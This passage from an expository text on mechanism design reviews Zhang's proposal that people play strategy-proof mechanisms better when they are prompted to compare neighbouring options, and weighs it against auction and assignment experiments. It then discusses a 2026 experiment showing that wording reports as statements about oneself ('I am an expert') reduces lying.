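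Zhang calls a mechanism *local improvement solvable* if such steps always end at a dominant strategy, whichever strategy a person starts from. The definition of a neighbour depends on the mechanism. For ranked lists, Zhang counts two lists as neighbours if they differ by a swap of two adjacent entries.

In a strategy-proof mechanism, if swapping two adjacent objects in a participant's ranking changes what she gets, it can only replace one of those objects with the other. Suppose the swap changes what she gets from *x* to *y*. The original list must rank *x* above *y*, and the new list must rank *y* above *x*, because otherwise someone whose true ranking was one of the lists would gain by submitting the other. The two lists disagree only about the swapped pair, so *x* and *y* must be that pair. A participant can therefore correct a wrong list one swap at a time by asking which of two objects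 she likes better.

This process can get stuck if she knows that some swaps can't matter. Suppose she is second in a serial dictatorship and prefers A, B, C and D in that order, but has listed A, C, D, B. Only her top two entries can affect what she gets, so swapping D and B gains her nothing, and either of the other swaps makes her worse off. No single swap improves the list, although moving B up two places would. In Li's experiment, subjects didn't know the others' priority scores, so any swap might have mattered.

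When the price in a clock auction reaches $3, leaving now and staying until $4 lead to different outcomes only if the last rival leaves at $3. Sealed bids of $3 and $4 also differ only in that case. Bidders in the clock auction face this comparison at each price in turn, whereas sealed bidders enter a number without being prompted to compare it with any other. Zhang therefore predicts that, if two versions of a rule are both local improvement solvable, people will play better in the one that draws attention to neighbouring options.

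### What local comparison explains

This account explains better than obvious dominance does why clock replays helped bidders in the Berlin sealed-bid auctions, because a replay shows a bidder each price in turn. It also fits the gain from picking objects one at a time under top trading cycles, although Zhang treats that gain as partial evidence because one person's picks can affect the menus that others see.

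The account also does better on some examples that obvious dominance classifies badly. In the pick-a-number game, a player who keeps moving to the better neighbouring number soon reaches the best one. In a Sudoku with two wrong cells, correcting only one still earns nothing, so the player can't tell from the payoff that the change helped.

Zhang assumes that a short comparison may help only if something draws attention to it. Esponda and Vespa's small auction provides some support for this, which Zhang doesn't discuss. Low and high bids differed in only one case, but many subjects bid too high until the instructions pointed that case out. Subjects received no feedback between these instructions and their decision, so learning can't explain the improvement.

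In Berlin, however, Zhang's account can't be distinguished from learning. The replay might have taught subjects to compare neighbouring bids, or only shown them how their own bids had turned out. Under both explanations, replay bidders should lag about one round behind live bidders, as they did when exits were hidden.

Other results fit poorly or not at all:

- Seeing rivals leave improved bidding on the live clock, but it changes neither the comparison at each price nor how prominent that comparison is.
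- In Bó and Hakimov's serial dictatorship, picking objects brought a large gain in truthfulness only when it also made the dominant strategy obvious. Obviousness therefore seems to help in a way that local comparison doesn't capture.
- The step-by-step rationing procedure in Texas asked people whether to move by one more unit, which is a comparison between neighbours, but it produced no better divisions.
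- Harstad's price lists also asked about one price at a time, without producing accurate bids.
- The account doesn't predict whether errors will be too high or too low, since people who compare neighbours should correct both.

Menu descriptions helped in median voting but not in the auction. Zhang argues that they failed in the auction because participants still had to give a single number and the descriptions included no comparison of two possible bids. But the menu description that helped in median voting didn't include a comparison of neighbouring votes either.

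The classification also depends on which options count as neighbours. Suppose a clock bidder with a value of 50 plans to leave at 45 but would stay until 60 if she were still in at 46. If neighbouring plans differ in only one decision, changing her decision at 45 means staying until 60, which could lose her money. No neighbouring plan improves on hers, so the clock auction fails the test. It passes if neighbouring plans are those with adjacent leaving prices. Zhang chooses the neighbours that each mechanism's presentation suggests, but has no formal measure of how strongly a presentation draws attention to them. This leaves some room to fit the account to results already known.

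Zhang's preliminary paper, dated October 2026, proposes an experiment that has not yet taken place. Participants would bid for several identical units in one of three formats. Some would submit sealed bids, some would state how many units they still wanted at each price of a rising clock, and some would answer a separate question about each unit. Nobody would see rivals leave. None of the formats is obviously strategy-proof for someone who wants two or more units, so obvious dominance could not explain the result if people bid best with separate questions.

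### When a report is a statement about oneself

The wording of a choice can also affect truthfulness because many people dislike lying, which has little to do with finding the best strategy. Brown, Park and Velez (2026) tested this in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, using a simultaneous game with 159 subjects at Texas A&M University. Two workers, who each knew privately whether they were a beginner or an expert, sent reports that determined their tasks and pay. A third subject, the "staffer", earned more when the reports revealed the workers' true types.

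Some workers chose between "Option A" and "Option B". Others had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert". The consequences were the same in both versions, but beginners chose the truthful option 20 percent of the time with neutral labels and 65 percent of the time when the alternative was typing a false statement.

The payoffs were unusually favourable to honesty. A beginner earned the same whichever option she chose, so lying and telling the truth were both dominant strategies. Her lie could raise the other worker's pay, but it hurt the staffer. She would therefore tell the truth if she disliked lying more than she wanted to help the other worker.

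In another version, workers could also decline to state their type, which made truth-telling a beginner's only dominant strategy. With neutral labels, this raised the share of truthful beginners only from 20 to 27 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. Typed statements raised it further, to 51 percent. The wording therefore mattered more than dominance. However, few people used the extra option, so lying cost a beginner only about 5 cents per round on average.

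This should favour direct mechanisms, because a student who is asked to list schools in her true order of preference makes a false statement if she swaps two of them, whereas a student who picks her second-favourite school from a menu has only made a choice. However, the experiment included no sequential mechanism, so it doesn't show that typed statements would make a direct mechanism work better than a step-by-step one. An organiser could also ask for a statement at each step of a sequential mechanism, for example with the question "Is this your favourite of the remaining schools?"

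A dislike of lying can only restrain people who know their report is false. It might discourage a student from hiding which school she likes best when she expects that school to reject her. It is less likely to help a bidder who sees her bid as a move in a game, since bidding $60 for something worth $50 to her doesn't feel like a lie about its value.
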